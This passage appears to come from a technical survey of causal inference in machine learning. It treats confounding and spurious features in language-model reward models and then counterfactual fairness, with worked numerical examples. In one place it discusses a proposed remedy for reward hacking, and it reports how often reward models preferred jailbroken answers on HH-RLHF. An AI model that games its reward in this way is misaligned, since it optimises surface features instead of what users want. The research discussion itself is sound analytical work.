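Their Theorem 1 states that with enough data the decoder's weights approach those it would have learned without artifacts, apart from an error due to artifacts changing which features the encoding selects. A one-dimensional example contradicts this. Let the intent W and the artifact Z be independent with variance 1, and let the prompt's representation be W and the response's be W + Z. The best weight would be 1 without artifacts, but least squares gives ½ with them, however large the sample. The artifacts don't average out, because the decoder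 has to fit each response separately. Its squared error is (Z − W)²/4, which depends on the artifact as much as on the intent. Theorem 2, which covers predictions for new responses, is consistent with this because its bound includes a term for the artifacts' size that does not shrink with more data.

The experiments also conflict with the idea that the score is unaffected by artifacts. In 300 test pairs, it favoured an original response over a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. A score unaffected by style would favour the original near 50% of the time, unless the rewrites had also obscured the content. This sensitivity may be what makes the method useful. Lu and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, their training produces the ordinary reward minus a multiple of the alignment score. Subtracting a score unaffected by length would not change how the reward responds to length.

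With a nine-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly from 83.22% to 86.83%. The paper's adaptation of RRM reached 85.93%. With a two-billion-parameter model, RRM did better, at 75.51% against 74.54% for the method. When the reward models chose the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%, but the plain win rate did not change.

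Lu and colleagues also compared longer and shorter versions of the same helpful answers. The ordinary reward model's preferences split about 25% to 75% between the two versions, while the new model's split 48% to 52%. This is good evidence that the systematic preference was largely gone, but it does not establish invariance. An even split could also come from a model that scores the long version much higher for some answers and the short version much higher for others. Measuring how much each answer's score changes between versions would distinguish these possibilities.

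Safety is a weak point, because a refusal contains little information about the harmful request and can look off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switched off the alignment term for the roughly 7% of training pairs with the most extreme differences. The nine-billion-parameter model's safety score still fell slightly, from 89.73 to 88.24.

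## What if the people giving feedback are the confounder?

The penalties and learned representations are designed for spurious factors in the text. But labels also depend on the people who give them, including how much they know about the subject and what they want from an answer. When people write their own prompts, these traits also influence which texts they judge, which makes the user a latent confounder of text and label. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this problem by treating preference learning as the estimation of causal effects.

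### The effect of a text on a label

In this framework the text t, a prompt with its two responses, is a treatment, and the preference label is the outcome. Let L(t) be the label a user would give to t, whether or not that user ever sees it. A reward model should predict the average of L(t) over all users, but the data show only how the people who saw t labelled it. Three assumptions, familiar from medical studies, make the two averages equal:

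- Consistency: the label on record for t is the one that L(t) describes. This fails if choices depend on which response appears first and nobody records the order.
- Unconfoundedness: which text a user sees carries no information about the labels that user would give.
- Positivity: every text of interest has a positive probability of appearing in the data.

Proposition 1 follows in two steps. By unconfoundedness, the average of L(t) over all users equals its average among those who saw t. By consistency, this second average equals their average recorded label. Positivity ensures that some users saw t. The argument does not use faithfulness, so effects that cancel do not invalidate it, but it can fail if an unmeasured trait influences both the prompt and the label.

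Positivity fails almost completely for text, because nearly every prompt and response in a dataset appears only once and most possible texts never appear. Proposition 2 therefore replaces texts with features. Latent sufficiency is the assumption that the label depends on the text only through certain features, much as RRM assumes that its two signals are sufficient. Latent positivity requires every combination of those features to occur with positive probability. If both hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, the average label for a new text equals the average label among training texts with the same features.

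Suppose the features are accuracy and a confident tone. If all the accurate answers in the data sound confident and all the inaccurate ones sound hesitant, two of the four combinations are missing. A reward for accuracy and a reward for confidence then fit the data equally well, but they give different scores to an accurate answer that admits doubt. Even if the missing combinations do appear, separating the two effects takes many more examples when they are rare. In a linear regression on two features with a correlation of 0.9, estimating each effect takes about five times as many examples as it would with uncorrelated features. At a correlation of 0.98, it takes about 25 times as many.

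The two latent assumptions are also in tension. A longer list of features is more likely to be sufficient, but the data must then cover more combinations. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations, more than the 700,000 original pairs in RRM's training data. A developer can avoid needing data on every combination by assuming that the features' effects add together, but can't test that assumption on combinations that never occur in the data.

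### When users judge answers to their own questions

Suppose a company has 1,000 experts and 1,000 laypeople each rate one of its chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down. Experts phrase their questions technically, so 80% of the answers they receive contain jargon, compared with 20% for laypeople. Experts are also easier to please, perhaps because they know what to ask for.

| Raters | Approval of answers with jargon | Approval of plain answers |
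|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% of 800 | 90% of 200 |
| Laypeople | 30% of 200 | 50% of 800 |
| Pooled | 70% of 1,000 | 58% of 1,000 |

Experts prefer plain answers by 10 points and laypeople by 20, but a reward model trained without information about who is rating will learn that jargon raises approval by 12 points. A language model trained on this reward would therefore get worse for both groups. Expertise confounds jargon and approval here, as effort confounded length and quality.

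If the company has recorded expertise, it can apply the adjustment formula for a measured common cause. Weighting the groups equally gives an approval rate of 55% with jargon and 70% without, so jargon lowers approval by 15 points. The adjustment requires positivity, which means that each group must sometimes receive jargon and sometimes not. If laypeople had never received jargon, the company would have no 30% figure to put into the formula.

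Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes part of the problem, because the same person judges both and their general generosity cancels out, but differences in taste remain. Suppose experts choose the more technical of two answers 80% of the time and laypeople 30% of the time. On a topic where experts write 90% of the prompts, the technical answer wins 75% of comparisons. If the chatbot becomes popular and experts write only 10% of the prompts, the technical answer would win 35%, but a reward model trained on the earlier comparisons would still score it higher.

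A network that takes the prompt as input may be able to infer what kind of user is asking and learn what each kind prefers. This works as long as a user's wording still indicates their expertise. But a patient who pastes a sentence from a medical report into the chatbot would receive the answer that a doctor prefers.

Users' goals can also be a confounder. Someone testing whether a chatbot will produce harmful content writes different prompts from someone who wants help with homework, and judges the answers by a different standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments cover both correlated features and user objectives. They illustrate how naive reward models fail and how causally inspired training can make reward models more robust.

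### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, their mood or the instructions they received. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats each of the alternatives. Borda count is a voting rule, and the training works like an election in which people who care a little have as much influence as people who care a lot.

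Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose one unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor responses that omit it. If low-income users gained only two units, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4 units, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Assigning raters at random does not help, because the comparisons do not record how strongly anyone feels. The learned ranking is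 correct in the special case where the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response.

Their remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, every response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With a gap of 1 between the means, standard deviations of 0.5 give a probability of 0.92, and standard deviations of 2 give 0.64. If the means are equal, the probability is 0.5 whatever the standard deviations. An even split between two answers therefore cannot show whether everyone is indifferent or half of the raters strongly prefer each one. The model has to infer the spread from patterns across many comparisons.

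Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on all the comparisons, its inputs don't include which standard the raters used. They measured how often each model gave the higher score to the harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving such an answer. They also measured how often its scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

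| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the jailbroken answer (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distribution over fixed score levels | Combined | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Same, judged by its 1% quantile | Combined | 13.4 | 66.2 |

In the first two rows, each model is good at its own task and poor at the other. Because the developer recorded the objective, they can decide openly how to weigh the two. But the records do not fully solve the positivity problem. The helpfulness labels mostly concern ordinary requests, so the helpfulness model's scores for jailbreaks are largely extrapolated.

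The method in the last row works without a record of the objective. A response that is helpful but harmful has widely spread scores, so judging it by the bottom of its distribution penalises it. The distributions also show that something relevant is missing, though they don't identify it. In the version with means and standard deviations, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data.

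This theory assumes that the hidden context has the same distribution for every pair of responses, so it covers disagreement among raters but not cases where users choose their own prompts. If mainly experts ask about a topic, their labels would vary less than the general public's would, and the model would underestimate how much the public disagrees.

### Clicks, copies and upvotes

Users of a deployed chatbot choose whether to give feedback as well as what to ask. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes, which are much cheaper than the judgments of hired annotators. Some of this feedback is mistaken, and users tend to react to responses they feel strongly about. The paper addresses both problems. For the second, it estimates a propensity score, the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response, and weights each training example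 by the inverse of that probability. For example, if only one in ten users reacts to a certain kind of response, each reaction counts ten times.

This corrects for differences between responses but not between users. Suppose 1,000 experts and 1,000 laypeople see the same answer, and all the experts like it but none of the laypeople do. If 20% of the experts and 5% of the laypeople react, the company receives 200 upvotes and 50 downvotes, an approval rate of 80% when the true rate is 50%. The propensity for this answer is 250/2,000, or 12.5%, so every vote has a weight of 8 and the estimate stays at 80%. With separate propensities for the two groups, the weights would be 5 and 20, and the estimate would be correct. Reweighting therefore assumes that whether people react is unrelated to what they think, once the factors in the propensity model are taken into account.

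Wang, Pan and colleagues use a loss that models how annotation errors arise, and they prove it equivalent to the loss without errors. *CleanRM* (2026) objects that denoising methods usually assume the same error rate for every example. It argues that raters agree about a response that violates a clear instruction but reasonably differ over one that trades practical help for empathy. Its approach adds a small set of clean labels. But when experts and laypeople want different things, neither label is an error, and whoever supplies the clean labels decides whose preference counts as true.

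Copying is harder to interpret than voting because a user may like an answer without copying it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a user copies an answer only if they both like it and are inclined to act. One network estimates the probability that the user likes an answer, and another estimates the probability that the user is inclined to act. Their outputs are combined to estimate the probability that the user liked an answer they didn't copy. The paper proves that the resulting loss is unbiased if these combined estimates equal the true probabilities.

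How often users copy an answer doesn't determine how many like it or how many of those who like it copy it. If 20% of users copy an answer, 40% could like it and half of those copy it, or 80% could like it and a quarter of those copy it. The loss also treats the two networks symmetrically, so swapping their outputs would fit the data equally well. The theorem's condition therefore assumes an answer to the question, which the data can't settle.

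The method nevertheless did well in experiments. Wang, Yang and colleagues took three datasets of explicit ratings, simulated which users would act, and hid the rest of the ratings. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the model's scores explained 79% of the variation in the true preferences, compared with 55% for a model that treated silence as dislike. The figures were 52% and 15% on UltraFeedback, and 31% and 12% on HelpSteer. Something other than the loss, perhaps the way training starts, must have determined what each network learned. The simulated probability of acting depended on the true preference and not on who the user was, so the results provide little evidence about confounding by users.

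### Changing how the data arise

A developer who pays raters can assign prompts to them at random, so that expertise no longer affects which texts a rater sees. In the jargon example, randomly assigning the chatbot's answers to raters would give the true approval rates of 55% and 70% without anyone recording expertise, provided the raters resemble the eventual users. Random assignment also changes what the labels mean, because a layperson who judges the answer to an expert's question may not know whether it would have satisfied the expert.

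To make accuracy vary independently of tone, the developer has to vary the responses deliberately, for example by producing accurate answers that sound hesitant. Randomizing the prompts does not do this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for targeted interventions because observational data are inherently limited. Varying the responses relies on the same assumption as Crome's rewrites, that changing one feature leaves the other relevant ones unchanged. It also leaves the raters' traits unchanged, so it solves a different problem from randomizing the prompts.

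Companies with large archives of past results may prefer to correct the data they have. Loghmani (2025) proposes a method for this, DeconfoundLM, in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*. Fine-tuning directly on historical outcomes can teach a language model spurious correlations, so DeconfoundLM removes the effect of known confounders from the reward. It could correct for expertise if the company had recorded it, but not for traits that nobody recorded.

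Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* turns each written reason into a direction in the network's representation space and trains the reward model to score behaviour along that direction. A layperson who writes "I couldn't follow the terminology" reveals an effect of jargon that doesn't show in the pooled ratings. The method assumes that people know why they chose as they did, but a rater swayed by length may sincerely say the longer answer was more thorough.

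### What could serve as an instrument?

If nobody can measure the relevant traits, an instrument might avoid the need to, provided that it affects the label only through the feature under study. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes this as a remedy for reward hacking. With Z as the instrument, D as the response and Y as the true preference, the estimated effect is

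Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D).

Fokoué requires the instrument Z to affect Y only through the response's true quality, not through surface features. Fokoué suggests using randomly assigned templates that fix a response's format independently of its content.

Random assignment makes the template independent of the user's expertise and goals. But a template acts on surface features by design, which is the route that Fokoué's condition rules out. If the template leaves the content alone, quality does not change, and the estimate's denominator is zero. If it changes quality slightly, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a template with bullet points raises quality by 0.1, each unit of quality raises ratings by 1, and the bullet points themselves raise ratings by 0.3. The estimate is then (0.1 + 0.3)/0.1 = 4, which is four times the true effect, and more data would reduce its variance but not this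 error. The formula also requires the true preference, while a developer has only labels that surface features may have influenced.

The causal graph in Fokoué's paper does not support the proposal either. It runs D → X → Ŷ ← U → Y, where X stands for surface features, Ŷ for the reward model's estimate, U for unobserved aspects of preference and Y for the true preference. The only path between the response and the true preference passes through a collider, Ŷ. In this graph, the two are therefore independent, so there is no confounding for an instrument to remove and no effect for it to estimate.

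Other candidate instruments have similar problems. A developer could randomly choose which of two language models answers a prompt, but the models will differ in length and tone as well as accuracy. A developer could also give the model a reference document at random, which should improve accuracy but will probably also add citations and make answers longer. With two instruments that change accuracy and length in different proportions, a developer could separate the two effects in a linear model, provided neither instrument changes anything else raters notice.

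Random formatting instructions are better suited to measuring how much format itself sways raters. Suppose a developer tells a language model to use bullet points on a random subset of prompts, and the instruction raises the share of answers with bullets from 10% to 70%. If approval rises by 6 percentage points, the estimated effect of bullets is 6/0.6 = 10 percentage points for the answers whose format the instruction changed. User traits cannot confound this estimate because the instruction is random. But the instruction could still bias the estimate by changing the content, for example if the model leaves out its reasoning to fit the format. The developer can check for some of these changes by having experts grade the accuracy of answers written with and without the instruction.

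## Does counterfactual fairness hold when the graph is wrong?

Group membership creates the same kind of problem as raters' expertise: it can influence the data behind a decision, and unmeasured factors often go along with it. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a causal definition of fair treatment. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and everything that group membership does not affect had stayed as it was. Let A be the protected attribute, such as race or sex, X the person's other recorded features and Ŷ the prediction. The definition requires

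P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′, where Ŷ(a′) is the prediction this person would have received as a member of group a′. This is counterfactual invariance with group membership as the factor that should not matter.

### Why hiding the attribute is not enough

The simplest alternative is to keep the protected attribute, A, out of the model's inputs. Kusner and colleagues give a car insurance example where this fails. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that prices on car color alone will charge them more. Suppose the preference for red is A + U, where A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, U is aggressiveness with variance 0.75, and accident risk equals U. A regression of risk on the preference alone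 has a slope of 0.75, so belonging to the group raises predicted risk by 0.75. A regression that also includes A recovers U exactly, so in this example the model needs A as an input to make fair predictions that don't depend on group membership.

Another option is to require that changing A has no effect on average. Kusner and colleagues object that this permits strong discrimination against half of a group if the other half is favored equally strongly. The exclusive-or example had the same structure.

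A prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute A does not affect, directly or indirectly, because changing A then leaves all the inputs unchanged. This proof relies on the graph but not on faithfulness. However, race and sex may affect nearly everything on record, so the analyst has to reconstruct unaffected variables from affected ones.

### The law-school predictor

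Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task is to predict a student's first-year law grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. Their graph has arrows from race and sex to all three, so neither input is usable as it stands. In their version with the strongest assumptions, GPA and LSAT are each a sum of group effects and an error term:

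GPA = constant + effect of race + effect of sex + error.

The analyst fits this equation, does the same for the LSAT, and predicts law grades from the two residuals. For a single two-valued attribute, the residual is the student's score minus their group's average. If the groups' average GPAs are 3.4 and 2.7, a student with a 3.7 in the first group and a student with a 3.0 in the second both have a residual of +0.3.

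The fair models were somewhat less accurate. The root-mean-square error was 0.873 for a model with all the features, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 for the residual model. A weaker version, which infers a hidden "knowledge" variable from the scores, had an error of 0.929. To check whether the first two models were counterfactually fair, Kusner and colleagues generated counterfactual students from the knowledge model. Predictions changed with race but barely with sex. This check assumes the graph is correct, so it could not have exposed a mistake in it. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable.

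### Which hidden factors break the guarantee

Suppose that an unmeasured factor, such as test anxiety, influences both grades and test scores but has nothing to do with group membership. Let G be the GPA and L the LSAT score, with

G = αA + e₁
L = βA + γG + e₂.

The hidden factor makes e₁ and e₂ correlated, so write e₂ = δe₁ + v, where v is uncorrelated with e₁ and A. Since e₁ = G − αA, substituting gives

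L = (β − δα)A + (γ + δ)G + v.

A regression of L on A and G gives these coefficients, and both are wrong as estimates of causal effects, so the analyst misjudges how grades affect test scores. But the residuals, e₁ and v, don't change when A changes, so the predictor is still counterfactually fair.

This protection depends on including an arrow from A to L, even if group membership has no direct effect on test scores. Suppose there is no such effect, A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, α = −1, δ = 0.5 and e₁ has variance 1. An analyst who correctly leaves the arrow out will regress L on G alone and overestimate the slope by 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Changing A from 0 to 1 lowers G by 1, so the residual for L rises by 0.4.

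A hidden factor associated with group membership does more damage. In the example with averages of 3.4 and 2.7, suppose that membership of the second group lowers GPA by 0.4 and that an unmeasured factor, perhaps the region where people grew up, accounts for the other 0.3 of the gap. The regression attributes the whole 0.7 to group membership. The student with a GPA of 3.0 has a residual of +0.3. In the first group, she would have had a GPA of 3.4, which is that group's average, so her residual would have been 0. The supposedly fair input would therefore differ by 0.3 between the two groups.

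Using the raw GPA would have been worse here, because it shifts by 0.4. But if membership accounted for −0.2 and the hidden factor for −0.5, the residual would shift by 0.5 and the raw GPA by only 0.2. An analyst can estimate only the sum from the data, and so cannot tell whether the correction helps. If membership instead lowered GPA by 0.4 and the hidden factor raised it by 0.4, the two would cancel and the groups would have equal averages. An analyst who relied on faithfulness would then conclude that there was nothing to correct, and the uncorrected input would shift by the full 0.4.

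### Fairness along some paths only

Full counterfactual fairness removes every effect of group membership, which may be more than an institution wants. A standard example, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to competitive ones. Path-specific fairness lets the analyst permit the effect of sex on admission through choice of department and forbid the direct effect.

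This flexibility makes the guarantee more sensitive to confounding. In the equations for G and L, the regression estimates the direct effect of group membership on test scores as β − δα. If β = −0.2, α = −0.4 and δ = 0.5, the estimate is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. An analyst who wanted to remove only the direct effect would find nothing to remove, although the true effect is −0.2. A predictor based on both residuals remains perfectly fair despite the same hidden factor.

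### How much unfairness can confounding cause?

Kilbertus and colleagues built a tool to measure how far a counterfactually fair predictor departs from fairness when the graph omits confounding. Model A is the analyst's graph, with independent errors. Model B has the same arrows but allows the errors to correlate, up to a limit p_max called the confounding budget. For two features, the procedure is:

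1. Fit Model A and train a predictor on its residuals.
2. Fit Model B with the correlation between the errors fixed at p_max.
3. Use Model B to calculate what each person's features would have been in the other group.
4. Convert these features into residuals with Model A's equations and run the predictor on them. The average squared change in its predictions is the counterfactual unfairness.

With more features, the algorithm uses gradient ascent to search for the worst set of correlations. The permitted correlations cannot always all be set to the limit at once. For example, if one error correlates equally with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, neither correlation can exceed about 0.71.

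On the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly for correlations up to about 0.1, changed slowly until about 0.9, and then rose again. The pattern was similar in a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where the task was to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. In both datasets, the counterfactually fair predictor was less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one with access to race and one without, at every level of confounding tested.

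That comparison is less favorable than it sounds. Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness by how far their predictions differed from the fair predictor's on the real data, not by how much those predictions would change if a person's group changed under Model B. Any legitimate information that only the ordinary predictors used therefore added to their measured unfairness.

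The source of the measured unfairness is also doubtful. Model B correlates the errors of the features with each other but not with race, and the derivation above shows that such correlations leave the residuals of a linear model fair. The same holds for the polynomial models in these experiments, as long as each equation includes all the terms of the earlier ones. The remaining possible causes are numerical error and the penalty on large coefficients, which affects the two models differently. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that slight misspecification caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the last. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about hidden factors associated with race, which are the more dangerous kind.

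Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for hidden factors that may link the protected attribute to the outcome, to intermediate variables or to background variables. They divide the disparity between groups into a direct effect of the attribute, an indirect effect through the intermediate variables, and a spurious part due to background variables associated with the attribute. A parameter Γ limits the strength of the hidden confounding, and Γ = 1 means there is none. If Γ = 2 and a group makes up half of otherwise comparable people, any hidden trait must be between two-thirds and four-thirds as common in that group as among comparable people overall.

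The method rewrites each of the three effects in terms of quantities that involve only one intervention at a time, then finds the largest and smallest values of each effect that Γ allows. A neural network can then learn to predict while keeping these worst-case values small. Unlike Kilbertus and colleagues' tool, the method does not assume additive errors. As with other bounds on confounding, someone has to justify the value chosen for Γ. In a case study on prison sentences, the unrecorded factors might include housing and family background, both of which could plausibly be strong confounders.

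### Selection and faithfulness

The law-school data also omit everyone who never applied. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that this alone can invalidate the usual models. Those models assume that the errors are independent and that the protected attribute shares no causes with other variables. These assumptions imply that if the men in the data had been born female, they would have looked like the women in the data. That would be reasonable in a randomised trial, but some men who applied to law school might never have taken the LSAT if they had been born female.

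Selection can turn a fairness correction into a penalty. Suppose sex has no effect on test scores, which are spread evenly from 0 to 100 among men and women. Men apply if they score at least 60, but women face discouragement and apply only if they score at least 70. Female applicants then average 85 and male applicants 80. A woman who scored 85 has a residual of 0, because her score equals the average for female applicants. If she were a man, she would still have scored 85, but her residual would have been +5. The predictor treats her like a man who scored 80, so it penalises women for having faced a higher barrier.

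Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model of the usual kind can have the right counterfactuals only if, among selected people, those counterfactuals are independent of group membership. Conditioning on selection normally breaks this independence, because selection is a collider between group membership and the other features. The independence holds if there is no selection, if selection is random, or if its influences balance exactly, but exact balance would violate faithfulness. Assuming faithfulness therefore undermines the fairness guarantee in this case.

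The condition has a testable consequence. If women are less likely than men to be in the dataset, no type of woman can have a chance of inclusion greater than women's overall chance divided by men's. For Adult, a standard dataset drawn from the US census, this limit is about 0.475. But Adult includes every census respondent who meets fixed rules on hours and earnings, so women who meet them have a chance of 1. If sex at birth is effectively random in the general population, then no model of the usual kind can have the right counterfactuals for Adult. Earlier path-specific results on Adult lose their basis for the same reason. Passing the test would not prove that a model is right. For the law-school data, where the limit is 0.753, the argument relies on the fact that people with different grades and scores are not equally likely to apply.

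A predictor that is fair according to such a model still has the same distribution of predictions for each group in the data, a property called demographic parity. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the causal method often achieves only demographic parity.

Statistical fairness measures can also be wrong. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied three sources of error: labels that stand in for the true outcome, people missing from the data, and other policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank charges on approved loans. All 14 benchmark datasets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. They drew a causal graph for each source and used sensitivity analysis to find the worst value a fairness measure could have.

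The researchers tested a predictor trained on Adult to satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the worst-case disparity reached its maximum possible value. Small errors can matter this much because error rates may depend on small subgroups. If women with high incomes make up 4% of a dataset, errors in 5% of the labels could affect all of them. Demographic parity was the most robust measure across the datasets, which makes sense because it doesn't use the true outcome. These are worst cases, and knowing how the errors arose can narrow the range of possible disparities considerably. When the researchers analyzed predictions of reoffending, removing one arrow into the recorded label was enough to identify the false negative rate exactly. They warn that an unrealistic assumption of this kind can give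 false confidence, and they recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

### Is changing someone's race or sex a well-defined intervention?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute an assumption that the earlier objections accept, that "the same person in another group" has a definite meaning. Causal graphs assume modularity, so the arrow from sex to choice of department must represent a mechanism that someone could alter without changing what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare this to religion, where belief in the Pope's authority is part of what Catholicism is rather than a separate cause or effect of being Catholic. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, we could not assume that "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects. They argue that the association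 of mathematics with men is likewise part of the social meaning of sex, so a graph cannot separate sex from it.

Kusner and colleagues had defended treating race and sex as causes, arguing that an intervention on race is shorthand for many more specific interventions. Each of these may be possible, even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, randomising the names on job applications changes how employers perceive an applicant's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can vary single features of individuals, but they object that the results do not isolate the effect of a category whose meaning depends on all those features together.

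The reply works well for the direct path. Whether this employer would have called back if the name had been different is a clear question that an experiment can answer. But the experiment doesn't show how to correct a test score for years of unequal schooling, and the prospect of making such corrections was the main attraction of counterfactual fairness. Fawkes and colleagues make a related point in their 2022 paper. To find out how the school would treat the same applicant with a different sex at the time of application, the analyst should change only the recorded sex and leave the grades as they are.

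The dispute also changes the estimated effect of race. In the GPA example, a hidden factor produced −0.3 of the gap. If that factor is neighborhood wealth, someone who treats race as an inherited trait will call it a confounder and put the effect of race at −0.4. Someone who thinks unequal wealth is part of what race means in that society may put the effect at −0.7, in which case the original residual was correct. Nobody can use data to decide between them. Defenders of path-specific fairness can reply that the method at least requires analysts to declare which paths they object to. This is an advantage over a single disparity figure, but it doesn't answer the objection that some of the paths are not separate mechanisms.

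Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, offer principles for spelling out the unstated social assumptions behind such counterfactuals. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead proposes criteria for discrimination that differ from interventional ones. Its tests on the law-school data show that the two approaches can produce different judgments of the same predictors.

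### Do causal fairness rules make decisions worse for everyone?

Even with the right graph, a counterfactually fair policy may have bad consequences. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants. Its decision makers value graduation and diversity but may weigh diversity differently. The paper proves that for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies any of several causal fairness rules is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that all of these decision makers would prefer some other policy with the same number of places. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each fair policy had an alternative that produced more graduates and admitted more applicants from the disadvantaged group.

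A second theorem shows that counterfactual fairness can reduce admissions to a lottery. Suppose the college sees only race and test score, and any student might have had any score if their race had been different. Suppose also that the highest chance of admission for any applicant is 80%. Fairness requires that applicant's chance to equal the average chance across the scores they might have had in the other group. Since no one's chance exceeds 80%, the average can be 80% only if everyone in the other group has an 80% chance. Applying the same argument to the other group shows that everyone in the first group also has an 80% chance, whatever their score. If the college also considers age, and race does not affect age, admission can depend on age but still not on score.

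Nilforoshan and colleagues point out an exception. If changing race would shift every student's score by the same constant, a college could use thresholds that differ by that constant. The law-school residual model can be both fair and useful only because it makes the same assumption, that everyone in a group gained or lost the same amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since the effects of race on test scores probably vary from person to person. The lottery result also does not apply to versions of path-specific fairness that compare broader classes of applicants, although the first theorem usually does.

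The "everyone" in the first theorem covers only decision makers with a certain kind of preference, not applicants who would lose their places or people who value equal treatment for its own sake. The theorem also leaves the size of the loss open, and a small loss might be acceptable. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so part of the problem comes from requiring exact equality, not from using causal graphs. The phrase "almost every" is less open to challenge here than in the defence of faithfulness for trained models, because nobody adjusts the population of applicants until a fairness rule becomes harmless.

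### Fairness guarantees for language models

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies these ideas to generated text. In its example, an analyst asks a language model for stories about job applicants and supplies each applicant's age and sex. The analyst wants education, but not the direct effect of sex, to influence employment and salary. The method extracts concepts from the request, obtains a causal diagram with a language model's help, and estimates the relationships from population data such as the American Community Survey. It then removes the effects the user has chosen, samples the applicant's attributes from the altered distribution, and has the language model write them into the story.

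The user can exempt paths that serve a legitimate purpose, which American law calls business necessity. The permitted effects can be identified if the exemptions also cover earlier causes that the protected attribute influences. To meet this condition, a user who exempts employment, for instance, would also have to exempt education.

The method is formally guaranteed to remove all discriminatory effects within the altered population model. This guarantee assumes that the error terms for education, employment and salary are independent of one another. Family background could easily violate this assumption by raising both education and salary. The estimated direct effect of sex on salary would then be wrong in the same way as the estimate of 0 in the test-score example. The guarantee also applies to the attributes in the population model, not to how the story describes them. Okanović and colleagues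 tested the method with four language models in three real-world settings and on a synthetic dataset, but only the synthetic dataset had a known causal structure to check the results against.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a generative model to produce counterfactuals, assuming that language models have learned causal knowledge from their training data. The paper acknowledges that the true causal model generally cannot be validated and that the reduction in bias depends on which model is assumed. It therefore aims for approximate fairness under plausible causal effects.

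A guarantee can also do without a graph of society. *COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) runs a language model on two versions of a prompt, the original and one with words such as gender or religious terms masked. It blends the two sets of predictions for the next token, the word or word fragment the model generates at each step, and permits only tokens that are likely enough under both. This reduced standard bias measures by 30% to 55% while leaving reasoning accuracy about the same.

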